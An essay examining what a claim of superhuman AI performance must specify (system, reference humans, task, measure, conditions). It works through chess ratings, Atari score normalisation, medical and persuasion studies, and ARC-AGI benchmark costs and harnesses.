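# Is "Superhuman Performance" Well Defined? Comparing AI Systems with Chess Champions and Other Human Experts

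## What a claim of superhuman performance has to specify

In artificial intelligence, superhuman performance means doing a task better than humans do. Researchers and journalists use the phrase for chess and Go programs, systems that predict the shapes of proteins or read X-rays, and language models that take human exams. They mostly don't specify which humans they mean, how much better the system is, or under what rules. Sometimes this does no harm because the gap is so wide that every reading gives the same answer, but often whether a system counts as superhuman depends on these details. Chess is a useful example because people and programs have played each other since the 1960s and both have numerical ratings.

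Even in chess, the date when machines overtook humans depends on the criterion. On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue completed a 3½–2½ victory over Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, instead chooses 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. No human had then been rated above 2851, Kasparov's peak. (Magnus Carlsen later reached 2882, still below Rybka's rating.) AI Impacts accepts the 1997 result but argues that winning a match does not imply having the higher rating, and it uses the rating as its criterion.

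### What a difference in rating predicts

An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number estimated from game results, such that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If A has the rating Ra and B has the rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

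Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a 200-point lead raises it to 0.76. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

Rybka's rating in 2006 was 51 points above Kasparov's peak. The formula converts that lead into an expected score of 0.57 points a game, or 3.4 points in a six-game match, which is close to the 3.5 that Deep Blue scored against Kasparov in 1997. The main difference between the two cases is the amount of evidence. A six-game match is weak evidence, because even if two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning it. Kasparov had also beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, so he was a point ahead over the twelve games. The Swedish list rested on thousands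 of games, but these were between programs, so comparing its ratings with Kasparov's assumes that human and engine ratings share a scale.

Later matches fit 2006 better than 1997. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and two more matches between leading players and programs were tied by the end of 2003. Programs on commercially available computers won decisively in 2005 and beat Kramnik decisively in 2006. If machines must beat champions routinely, not just once, the match results point to roughly the year that AI Impacts got from the ratings.

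Carlsen was rated 2837 in 2025, and the strongest engines are rated about 3700, a difference of 863 points. Dividing that by 400 gives 2.16, and ten to that power is about 144, so the human's expected score per game, E, is 1/145, or 0.0069. Over 100 games, the human would be expected to score about 0.7 points, which means one or two draws and no wins.

That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has played the hundred games. The engine's rating comes from games against other engines and the human's from games against humans, while the curve that converts a rating gap into an expected score is based on games between players much closer in strength. The conversion table of FIDE, the world chess federation, already treats a gap of 800 points as a perfect score, so under that table the human would score zero instead of the formula's 0.7. On the other hand, tests of Elo's original model found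 that weaker players win more often than it predicts. The engine is certainly stronger, but the exact figure of 0.7 is unreliable.

It also matters who "the champion" is. Carlsen gave up the world title in 2023 but remained the highest-rated player, at 2804 in the December 2026 list, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. The reigning champion in November 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju, was rated 2710 and ranked 26th in the world, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион*. The formula gives him an expected 0.3 points in 100 games against the same engine, half the figure for a player rated 2837. The engine is so far ahead of both players that the choice between them makes no important difference today. In 1997 or 2006, when the machine was ahead by some fifty points, choosing the titleholder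 rather than the top-rated player could have changed whether it counted as superhuman.

### The five parts of a claim

Both dates are right by their own criteria. To see what each date means, we have to write it out as a full superhuman claim, which states that a specific system outperforms specific humans at a specific task, on a specific measure, under specific conditions.

| | The claim for 1997 | The claim for 2006 |
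|---|---|---|
| System | Deep Blue, in the version IBM had upgraded since 1996 | Rybka 1.2 on a PC with a 1200 MHz processor |
| Humans | Kasparov, the reigning champion | The highest-rated player on record |
| Task | Chess against one human opponent | Chess, chiefly against other programs |
| Measure | Points in the match | Elo rating |
| Conditions | Six games under tournament rules | Thousands of games at tournament speed on standard hardware |

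Changing one entry moves the date, sometimes by years. If faster time limits count, the date could be 1994, when the program Chess Genius eliminated Kasparov from an official rapid tournament. If a single game at the normal pace is enough, the date is 1996, when Deep Blue won the first game of a match it went on to lose. If the claim is about software that anybody could buy instead of IBM's supercomputer, 1997 is far too early, because the best program on the Swedish list at the end of that year was rated 2418, which is more typical of an international master than of a champion. Replacing Kasparov with a mixed field of players also changes the result. At the 1997 Aegon tournament in The Hague, fifty humans played fifty computers over six rounds. The computers finished ahead by 151½ points to 148½, but one human, Yona Kosashvili, won all six of his games.

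Chess has a built-in measure of performance because one side's win is the other side's loss, but most tasks do not. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which gives a formal, game-by-game definition of a superhuman system, concedes that the word's meaning is unclear in games that are not zero-sum, where both players may gain or both may lose. In a negotiation, one bargainer may take the larger share while another leaves both parties richer, and "outperforms" could refer to either. In addition to its test of results, the paper requires that human experts not judge the system's strategy to be below average in any game. This supplies the missing criterion but makes human opinion part of the measure.

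Whether a system's performance counts as superhuman can depend on its budget, so the conditions of the claim have to include one. A system can outperform people but need far more effort or money to do it. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark, more than the average paid online worker. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would do the same work for about $5.

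### Vague, incomplete or incoherent

"Superhuman" could fall short of a definite meaning in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

A vague term has clear cases and borderline ones. "Tall" is the usual example. Someone who is two metres in height is tall, and someone who is a metre and a half isn't. For a person in between, knowing their exact height doesn't settle whether they are tall, and neither would more facts, so somebody has to choose a cutoff.

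"Superhuman" is an incomplete term, like "nearby". "The station is nearby" is neither true nor false until it is clear what the station is near to, but then it may be perfectly definite. CheXNet, a system that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists with whom its makers compared it in 2017. It was superhuman at the task relative to adults in general and to the typical radiologist in the study, but not relative to the best of the four. There is no further fact about whether it was superhuman as such. The dispute over 1997 and 2006 is mostly of this kind, so it is resolved once both sides state their criterion. Some vagueness remains even then, because a speaker may want more than just any lead, and people would start to disagree about whether a lead is large enough at around fifty rating points.

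A term is incoherent if no way of specifying it gives it a meaning, as with "north of the North Pole." Superhuman intelligence in general is more open to this suspicion than superhuman skill at a named task, and *From AGI to ASI* and other recent work distinguish the two. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* observes that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds, although people who speak of superhuman intelligence imagine a rough spectrum. The lack of a measure does not by itself show incoherence. People could tell hot from cold before thermometers existed, and a scale for intelligence may simply not have been built yet. To show incoherence, one would have to show that no sensible ordering exists, for example because each of two minds beats the other at half of what matters and nothing determines how to weight the halves. Chess could have had a smaller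 version of this problem. A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, so the rating system works only to the extent that such cycles are rare.

### The definitions on offer

Published definitions differ in which of these defects they repair. The loosest, in AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), calls a system superhuman if it is "meaningfully more capable" than a human-level system. "Meaningfully" is vague, probably on purpose, and "human-level" is incomplete. The same entry notes that one would first have to settle whether running costs count, which human skills the machine has to reproduce, and whether a machine that gives every customer a slightly worse but far cheaper haircut has matched the hairdresser. It adds that the first system to equal people at every skill would in practice be well ahead of them at many,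 so "human-level" and "superhuman" would apply to the same machine.

*We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* defines superhuman as "far better than the top humans". By that definition, chess engines became superhuman in neither 1997 nor 2006. Manheim, the paper's author, holds that they were not wildly better than the best grandmasters until around a decade after Deep Blue. The Swedish rating list supports this. Its top engine was rated 2935 at the end of 2007, and a year later the top rating was 3238, high enough to predict a score of nine points out of ten against Kasparov at his peak rating. Part of the increase was due to the testers' switch to a much faster computer between those dates.

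Arbital, a reference site for AI alignment, has a stricter definition. Its entry *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* defines the superhuman level as the one at which "the AI always wins" and gives computer chess in 2006 as the example. AI Impacts gives the same date but uses a looser criterion. A program with Rybka's lead would be expected to score 57 points in 100 games against Kasparov at his peak, which is far from always winning. The entry's other levels are more useful. It separates superhuman play from optimal play, which nothing could improve on, and points out that people learn to play tic-tac-toe optimally with a little practice. No machine can be superhuman at tic-tac-toe, at least in the quality of its moves, so a claim of superhuman performance can fail because of the task, however good the system is.

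*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, gives the definition with the most institutional weight. It ranks systems by performance and defines the middle levels by percentiles of skilled adults, meaning adults who have the skill in question. The "Exceptional" level begins at the 99th percentile. The top level, "Superhuman", requires that the system "outperforms 100% of humans". This settles the margin, since any lead over everybody is enough, and nearly settles which humans count. It leaves the measure and conditions to whoever applies the definition. The paper's examples show how much room that leaves. It places the chess engine Stockfish and DeepMind's AlphaZero at the top level and Deep Blue one level below, although Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in a match. The paper describes its placements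 as approximate and doesn't explain this one, which makes sense if outperforming a person means being reliably stronger, since six games could not show that.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a test that specifies nearly everything a claim of superhuman performance needs. It compares a system with vetted groups of human experts on the same tests, with the same infrastructure and price cap. For each family of tasks, it divides the average difference in quality between the system and the experts by the standard error of that difference, which is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The system counts as superhuman on that family if the result, called the standardised margin, reaches a threshold such as 2.

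Deep Blue's victory in the 1997 match does not satisfy the rule if each game counts as a task. Deep Blue lost the first game, won the second, drew the next three and won the last, so the differences in points are −1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and +1. Their mean is 0.17 and their standard deviation is 0.75. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.31. The mean divided by the standard error is about 0.54, far below the required 2. To reach 2, Deep Blue would have had to keep scoring at the same rate for about eighty games.

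The rule has a weakness in the other direction. The standardised margin grows with the number of tasks, however small the lead, so it is evidence that a lead exists but indicates little about its size. Two players ten rating points apart are practically equal, with an expected score of 51.4 to 48.6 over a hundred games. If they draw half their games, the better player should pass the threshold of 2 after about 2,400 games. Someone who uses "superhuman" in Manheim's sense would have to add a minimum lead, in rating points or whatever unit the task provides.

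## Choosing which humans the machine must beat

The humans named in a claim of superhuman performance are its reference group. Someone choosing between a program and the local doctor needs a different reference group from someone asking whether any human can still beat the program.

| Reference group | Question it answers | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | Is the system better than somebody without training? | The user would otherwise do the task alone |
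| The average practitioner | Is it better than the professional a client would probably get? | Deciding whether to consult or employ it |
| A panel of experts | How does it compare with particular professionals on identical cases? | Testing a product, when the profession is too large to test in full |
| The best living person | Can anybody alive still beat it? | Contests, and work for which a client could hire the very best |
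| The best ever recorded | Has it gone beyond everything that people have achieved so far? | Claims about the limits of human ability |
| Experts working as a team | Can it do the work of an organisation? | Research, engineering and other work that no individual does alone |

Moving from one row to another can change the verdict on the same system. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a bar exam score in the 90th percentile of test takers. A later analysis, which the essay *Superhuman?* summarises, found faults in that comparison and put the model in the 69th percentile of all candidates but only the 48th percentile of those who passed. Only candidates who pass can become lawyers, so GPT-4 scored higher than most people who sat the exam but slightly lower than the typical new lawyer.

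The essay also describes a trial in which actors playing patients exchanged text messages with one of 20 primary care doctors or with a medical language model from Google. Doctors who rated the conversations put the model ahead on 28 of 32 criteria and level on the other four. Whether some other doctor might have outscored the model matters little to a patient who would otherwise see whoever is on duty.

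The choice between an individual and a team as the benchmark matters most when a task is broad. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, people without specialist knowledge score about 35%, and experts score roughly 90% in their own fields. The 90% figure describes a hypothetical team, with historians answering the history questions and physicians the medical ones. A system that scores 91% on the whole exam would barely beat this team but would far outscore any one member, because most experts know little more than a layperson outside their own subject.

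### Atari games and the world records

AI researchers have long tested game-playing agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error, on about sixty games for the Atari console. A good score is 21 in one game and several hundred thousand in another, so researchers convert each result into a human-normalised score. The usual formula, which appears in *LLM-Explorer* (2025) among many other papers, is

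human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "agent", "random" and "human" stand for the points that the agent, a program pressing buttons at random and the human baseline each score. Random play gets 0% and the human gets 100%.

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earns 30.5. The strongest agents reach 864, for a normalized score of (864 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7) = 2,994%. In Pong, the score is the margin of victory, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. Random play loses by an average of 20.7 points and the human wins by 14.6, so an agent that wins every game 21–0 gets 118%, the maximum. The same percentage in Breakout would be only a modest lead over the human.

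The human scores come from a 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind and are still in use, but researchers don't agree on whom they represent. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) normalises its results with them and calls them professional scores, while *LLM-Explorer* describes them as an average for human players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes them as "beginner" scores and argues that it is misleading to claim superhuman performance based on them.

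Toromanoff and colleagues applied the same formula to the human world records, which existed for 58 of their 61 games. The records had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%, while Rainbow, then the leading agent, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. In the typical game, Rainbow gained twice as many points over random play as the baseline human, and the record holder gained 44 times as many. When they rescaled the results so that the world record counted as 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

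The mean of the records, 99,300%, is far higher than the median because a few games produce enormous percentages, some of them by letting a skilled player go on scoring for hours. The lower half of the 58 games, where no record exceeds 4,400%, contributes at most about 2% of the sum of all the percentages. The median stays the same however extreme the top scores become, which is why Toromanoff and colleagues considered it the more relevant figure.

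A small denominator in the formula has the same effect as a huge score. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent called LBC on 57 games. In one of them, James Bond, the baseline human scores only 274 points more than random play, so the formula turns LBC's 623,300 points into 227,638%. This one game accounts for 40% of LBC's overall mean of 10,078%. Without it, the mean would fall to about 6,200%, while the median would fall only from 1,666% to about 1,560%. Choosing the mean or the median can also reverse the order of two agents. LBC's mean is twice that of DeepMind's MuZero, but MuZero has the higher median, at 2,041%.

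Because of such problems, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes counting the games in which an agent at least equals the world record. LBC beat 24 records, but it scored below the ordinary human baseline in six games, including Private Eye, where it got 15,100 points to the human's 69,571. LBC is therefore "superhuman at Atari" on average, but in fewer than half of the games if the standard is the record, and not at all if it has to beat even the ordinary baseline in every game. The older standard is much easier to meet. According to *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), BTR, an agent designed for a desktop computer, beats the usual human score in 52 of 60 games.

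World records have their own bias, against the machine. A record is the best single result any player has achieved, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues scored agents by their average over 100 games. The record holder would presumably not average the record either, so an agent can be better than any living player and still average less than the record. Chess ratings are less biased in this way, because even a peak rating reflects many games.

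### What a panel of four can show

Medicine has no world records, so researchers assemble a panel of doctors. For *CheXNet* (2017), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues asked four Stanford University radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, to look for pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images marked as pneumonia that really show it) and recall (the share of images showing pneumonia that the reader marks).

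The only answers available for scoring were the readers' own, so an X-ray counted as really showing pneumonia if the reader whose answers were being taken as correct had said it did. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet in turn, then averaged the results. They scored CheXNet against the four radiologists in the same way. The F1 score therefore measured agreement with the other readers, and a radiologist who spotted a pneumonia that everyone else had missed would have lost points for it.

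The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, with an average of 0.387. CheXNet scored 0.435, and its lead over the average was barely statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084). The best radiologist's confidence interval ran from 0.390 to 0.492 and CheXNet's from 0.387 to 0.481, so 420 images were too few to tell which of the two was better. The evidence shows that CheXNet exceeded the average of these four radiologists, which is a narrower finding than the claim in the paper's summary that it exceeds practising radiologists. The result is also nine years old and doesn't show how current systems compare with radiologists.

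Even a clear win over all four would not have shown that the system could beat the best radiologist. A random sample of n people divides the profession, on average, into n + 1 equal parts. If the panel was drawn at random, its best member would therefore stand at the 80th percentile on average, with one radiologist in five better. The chance that a random panel of four includes anybody from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, and it takes a panel of 69 to raise that chance to 50%. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, while the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it.

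The person with the highest score on a panel was probably lucky as well as skilled, and would do a little worse on new cases. A small panel's top score can therefore overstate that person's ability and still understate the ability of the best human.

### Debate champions and canvassers

One way around the sampling problem is to look for unusually good people instead of drawing at random. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers subtracted the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI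 about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Laypeople selected by a tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, changed agreement by about 13 points, 8.2 more than the random laypeople and 4.6 more than the debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

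In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Months later, in September 2026, the AI systems' effect on political attitudes relative to the control group had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI systems nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

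The AI's lead appears to come from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

It is unclear whether these were the best human persuaders. In chess, a rating list identifies the best player because everybody on it plays the same game. Persuasion has no such list, and success in one form of it may not carry over to another. Debaters win titles by impressing judges under formal rules, which is different from changing a stranger's mind in a text chat. The study also suggests that credentials are a poor guide. The 87 laypeople, who had come through a four-round tournament of 1,154 entrants in the same kind of conversation, did about as well as canvassers with a median of some 10,000 professional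 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians may do better, and so may persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

The researchers also looked for individuals who could match the AI. They made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, counting the coached debaters twice, and adjusted for luck by pulling extreme results towards the group's average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. They then used the spread within each group to calculate the chance that a new member would outdo the AI. The highest chance was 0.09%, for the tournament-selected laypeople.

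That chance is tiny for one person, but in a country of 50 million adults, five million would belong to the top tenth from which the tournament's winners came, and 0.09% of five million is 4,500 people. This extrapolation relies on the far tail of a bell curve fitted to 87 persuaders, so the true number could be zero. Even so, beating everybody in a study falls short of outperforming 100% of humans, which Morris and colleagues require for their top level. However, the differences among the debaters were too small to detect. If strong persuaders really are that similar, the best of them may be only slightly better than the champions in the study. The results are good evidence that these systems are superhuman relative to expert debaters and canvassers in text conversations with strangers, but they don't show whether the systems are better than the best human persuader.

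### A target that moves

People can also improve, sometimes by learning from the machine that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which board game players got better after exposure to programs stronger than any human. Such improvement matters most where the program's original lead was small. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, in 2016. If professionals have since learned from programs like it, the same version of AlphaGo would face stronger opponents today.

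The coaching experiment tested whether something similar would happen in persuasion. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with a record of how much each had changed the other person's mind, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.5 to 2.5) that includes zero. However, they had only eight hours to learn a new style, while board-game players have had years to study with engines.

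The best-ever standard also changes whenever someone sets a new record. Rybka's 2006 rating was 51 points above Kasparov's peak but only 20 above Carlsen's later peak. A claim based on a narrow lead therefore needs to include the date of the human record as well as the system's version number. The date hardly matters for today's chess engines, because the human record has risen by 31 points since Kasparov's peak while the top engine rating has risen by about 800 since Rybka.

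## Making the conditions comparable

In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems beat the coached debaters only when they could write at their own length and speed. Whether to limit length and speed depends on what the tester wants to learn. The unrestricted contest matters more to somebody worried about political propaganda, because nobody running such a campaign would slow the AI down. The restricted contest is more useful for finding out whether the AI argues better than a debater. A tester faces the same choice with every condition that could decide the result.

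| Condition | Case for making it equal | Case for letting each side work in its own way |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Most players do better with longer to think | Speed is often the reason for using a machine |
| Money and computation | Enough spending can get a high score out of a poor method | Prices fall, so an expensive result may soon be a cheap one |
| Number of attempts | Repeated tries can turn luck into a score | People also try out ideas in their heads and reject them |
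| Tools and reference material | A tool may do the hard part of the task | Professionals use tools at work |
| Practice | Equal practice shows who learns faster | A client cares how good the work is, whatever the training took |
| Input and output | Perfect vision or instant clicks can win without better decisions | Software has no reason to share the limits of eyes and hands |
| Rules | Simplified rules can remove what the humans are best at | The simplified task may be worth doing in itself |

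A tester cannot make conditions completely equal, since human experts cannot run on a processor or be copied a thousand times. The tester can equalise the conditions that are relevant to the question and report the others.

### Time

Around 1997, the time limit could decide whether a human or a chess program won. In July 1998, Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, played eight games against Rebel 10, a program for ordinary PCs. Rebel won the four five-minute games 3–1 and the two fifteen-minute games 1½–½. Anand won the two slow games 1½–½, with two hours allowed for the first forty moves.

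Rebel therefore won the match 5–3, but the score depended heavily on the schedule. If the match had included two five-minute games and four slow ones, and both sides had scored at the same rates, it would have ended 4–4. Eight games are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit Kasparov's experience. He lost to a commercial program at a rapid pace three years before Deep Blue beat him in a slow match.

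This is probably because a program checks a huge number of positions even in a few seconds, so it rarely overlooks the simple tactics that a person in a hurry often misses. With two hours, a grandmaster can catch most of these errors and plan further ahead than the program has time to search. Today's engines win at any speed from the normal starting position, but the time limit still matters when the engine starts without one of its pieces.

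### Money and attempts

The cost of o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC-AGI puzzles, is less certain than the usual figure of $3,000 per puzzle suggests. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, first estimated about $3,400 per puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In spring 2025 it raised the estimate to as much as $30,000 by using the prices of a more expensive OpenAI model. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) had argued that the cost made the result less impressive, and many people had told him that the price would soon come down. In April 2025 he found that the estimate had risen tenfold.

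The current version of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a price of $4,560 per puzzle. The system processed 5.7 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, to answer 100 puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, the list price of the later model o3-pro, that comes to $456,000. A customer might have paid this much, but OpenAI may have spent far more or less. The amount of computation stayed the same through all the revisions, which is a good reason to report it along with the price.

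o3 scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts per puzzle and 75.7% with six, which cost about $27 per puzzle. The larger run therefore cost about $453,000 more and solved about twelve more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional one. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the benchmark's private puzzles, which are separate from the hundred given to o3, scored 97% and 98%.

A similar score is now cheap. In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 at its low effort setting scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per puzzle. That is about 1/6,800 of o3's price and less than a seventh of the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. The people who told Ord to wait were right, though it took longer than they expected. His point about the 2024 result still holds, because a buyer in 2024 could not have got that score at the later price.

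The effect of allowing more attempts depends on whether the tester or the system picks the final answer. If a system has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle and the tester gives credit when any of ten independent answers is right, its chance of getting credit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if it cannot tell which answer is correct. o3, by contrast, had to choose from its 1,024 attempts without being told which were correct, much as a person rejects several ideas before writing one down. It seems fairest to count such private attempts as part of the computation and to equalise only the number of answers that the tester marks.

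### Memory and tools in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover how the controls work and what the goal is. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize observed 458 people playing to obtain a human reference. For each level, the reference is the median number of actions used by the players who finished it. A system that takes more actions than this to finish the level loses part of the credit.

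A score of 100% is a higher standard than the average tester's play, because each level's median leaves out people who failed it, and finishing one level quickly can't fully make up for failing another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

The same article explains why the harness, the software around the model, has such a large effect. A language model retains only what the harness sends back to it with each new request. In the tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

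OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested the next model itself.

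That model was GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported its scores on 55 non-public games, using two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but at different reasoning-effort settings.

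| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 points higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness. The harness mattered more than effort, since Astra did far better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at full effort. The adapter's better memory also made every run cheaper.

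ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives all companies' models the same minimal interface, and because it believes a truly general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The first argument is strong for comparing models with each other. For comparing a model with people, though, the adapter seems closer to equal conditions, because none of the human testers had to forget their reasoning after each move. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, acknowledges that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

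Reports don't always compare systems under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 99.9% came from the adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

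Later models have scored at or near the maximum. By 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter run and is far above Astra's best score on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the moving patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. Most members of the public couldn't use a code interpreter, so giving the testers one would make the conditions only nominally equal. In a comparison with professional programmers,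 it would make little sense to deny either side a code interpreter.

### Practice

People used to do better than programs when both had the same amount of practice. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a study from 2011 in which people and a program learned to sort images into two categories from the same amount of training data. The people made errors 13.7% of the time and the program 50%, which is no better than guessing. We can't draw conclusions about current systems from this result, but it shows why the amount of training data matters in a comparison. A program that needs a million examples may end up more accurate than a person who needed ten, which would make it superhuman at sorting the images but worse than humans at learning to sort them.

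Equal practice is hard to define. OpenAI trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The human solvers may never have seen such a puzzle, but they had spent decades dealing with objects, shapes and symmetry. ARC-AGI-3 reduces the problem by using unfamiliar games that require only very basic knowledge of this kind, though developers can still train models on the public games and similar ones.

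### What the machine sees and does

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is the best-known case in which a system's input and output affected how its skill was judged against that of humans. Players of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, direct dozens of units while moving a camera around a map too large for the screen. In matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by 5–0 each. It received information about the whole visible map at once, so it did not need to move a camera. On average it performed fewer actions per minute than Komincz, but in decisive battles it had bursts of speed and precision that no human could match.

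DeepMind then let Komincz play one game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera, and he won. That version had also trained for less time, so the camera may not fully explain its loss.

For a larger test later that year, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. The program played people on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. This result is weaker than two 5–0 victories might have suggested, since one ranked player in 500 was still at its level or better. But it is better evidence of strategic skill, because fast clicking explains less of it. The limits would be unnecessary if the goal were only to have a machine win at StarCraft by any means.

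### The rules in force

OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Each of the five players on a Dota 2 team controls a character called a hero. OpenAI's matches allowed 17 of the 117 heroes in the full game at the time and excluded some abilities that let a player control additional units.

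OpenAI Five played professionals at a version of Dota 2 with 17 heroes instead of 117, which cut the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. Both sides followed the same restrictions, but were not equally affected by them. The professionals had spent years learning how the full range of heroes interact, and most of that knowledge did not apply. OpenAI Five had trained on the smaller game for the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Its results support a claim of superhuman performance at Dota 2 with 17 heroes. OpenAI retired the system afterwards, so nobody knows how it would have done in the full game.

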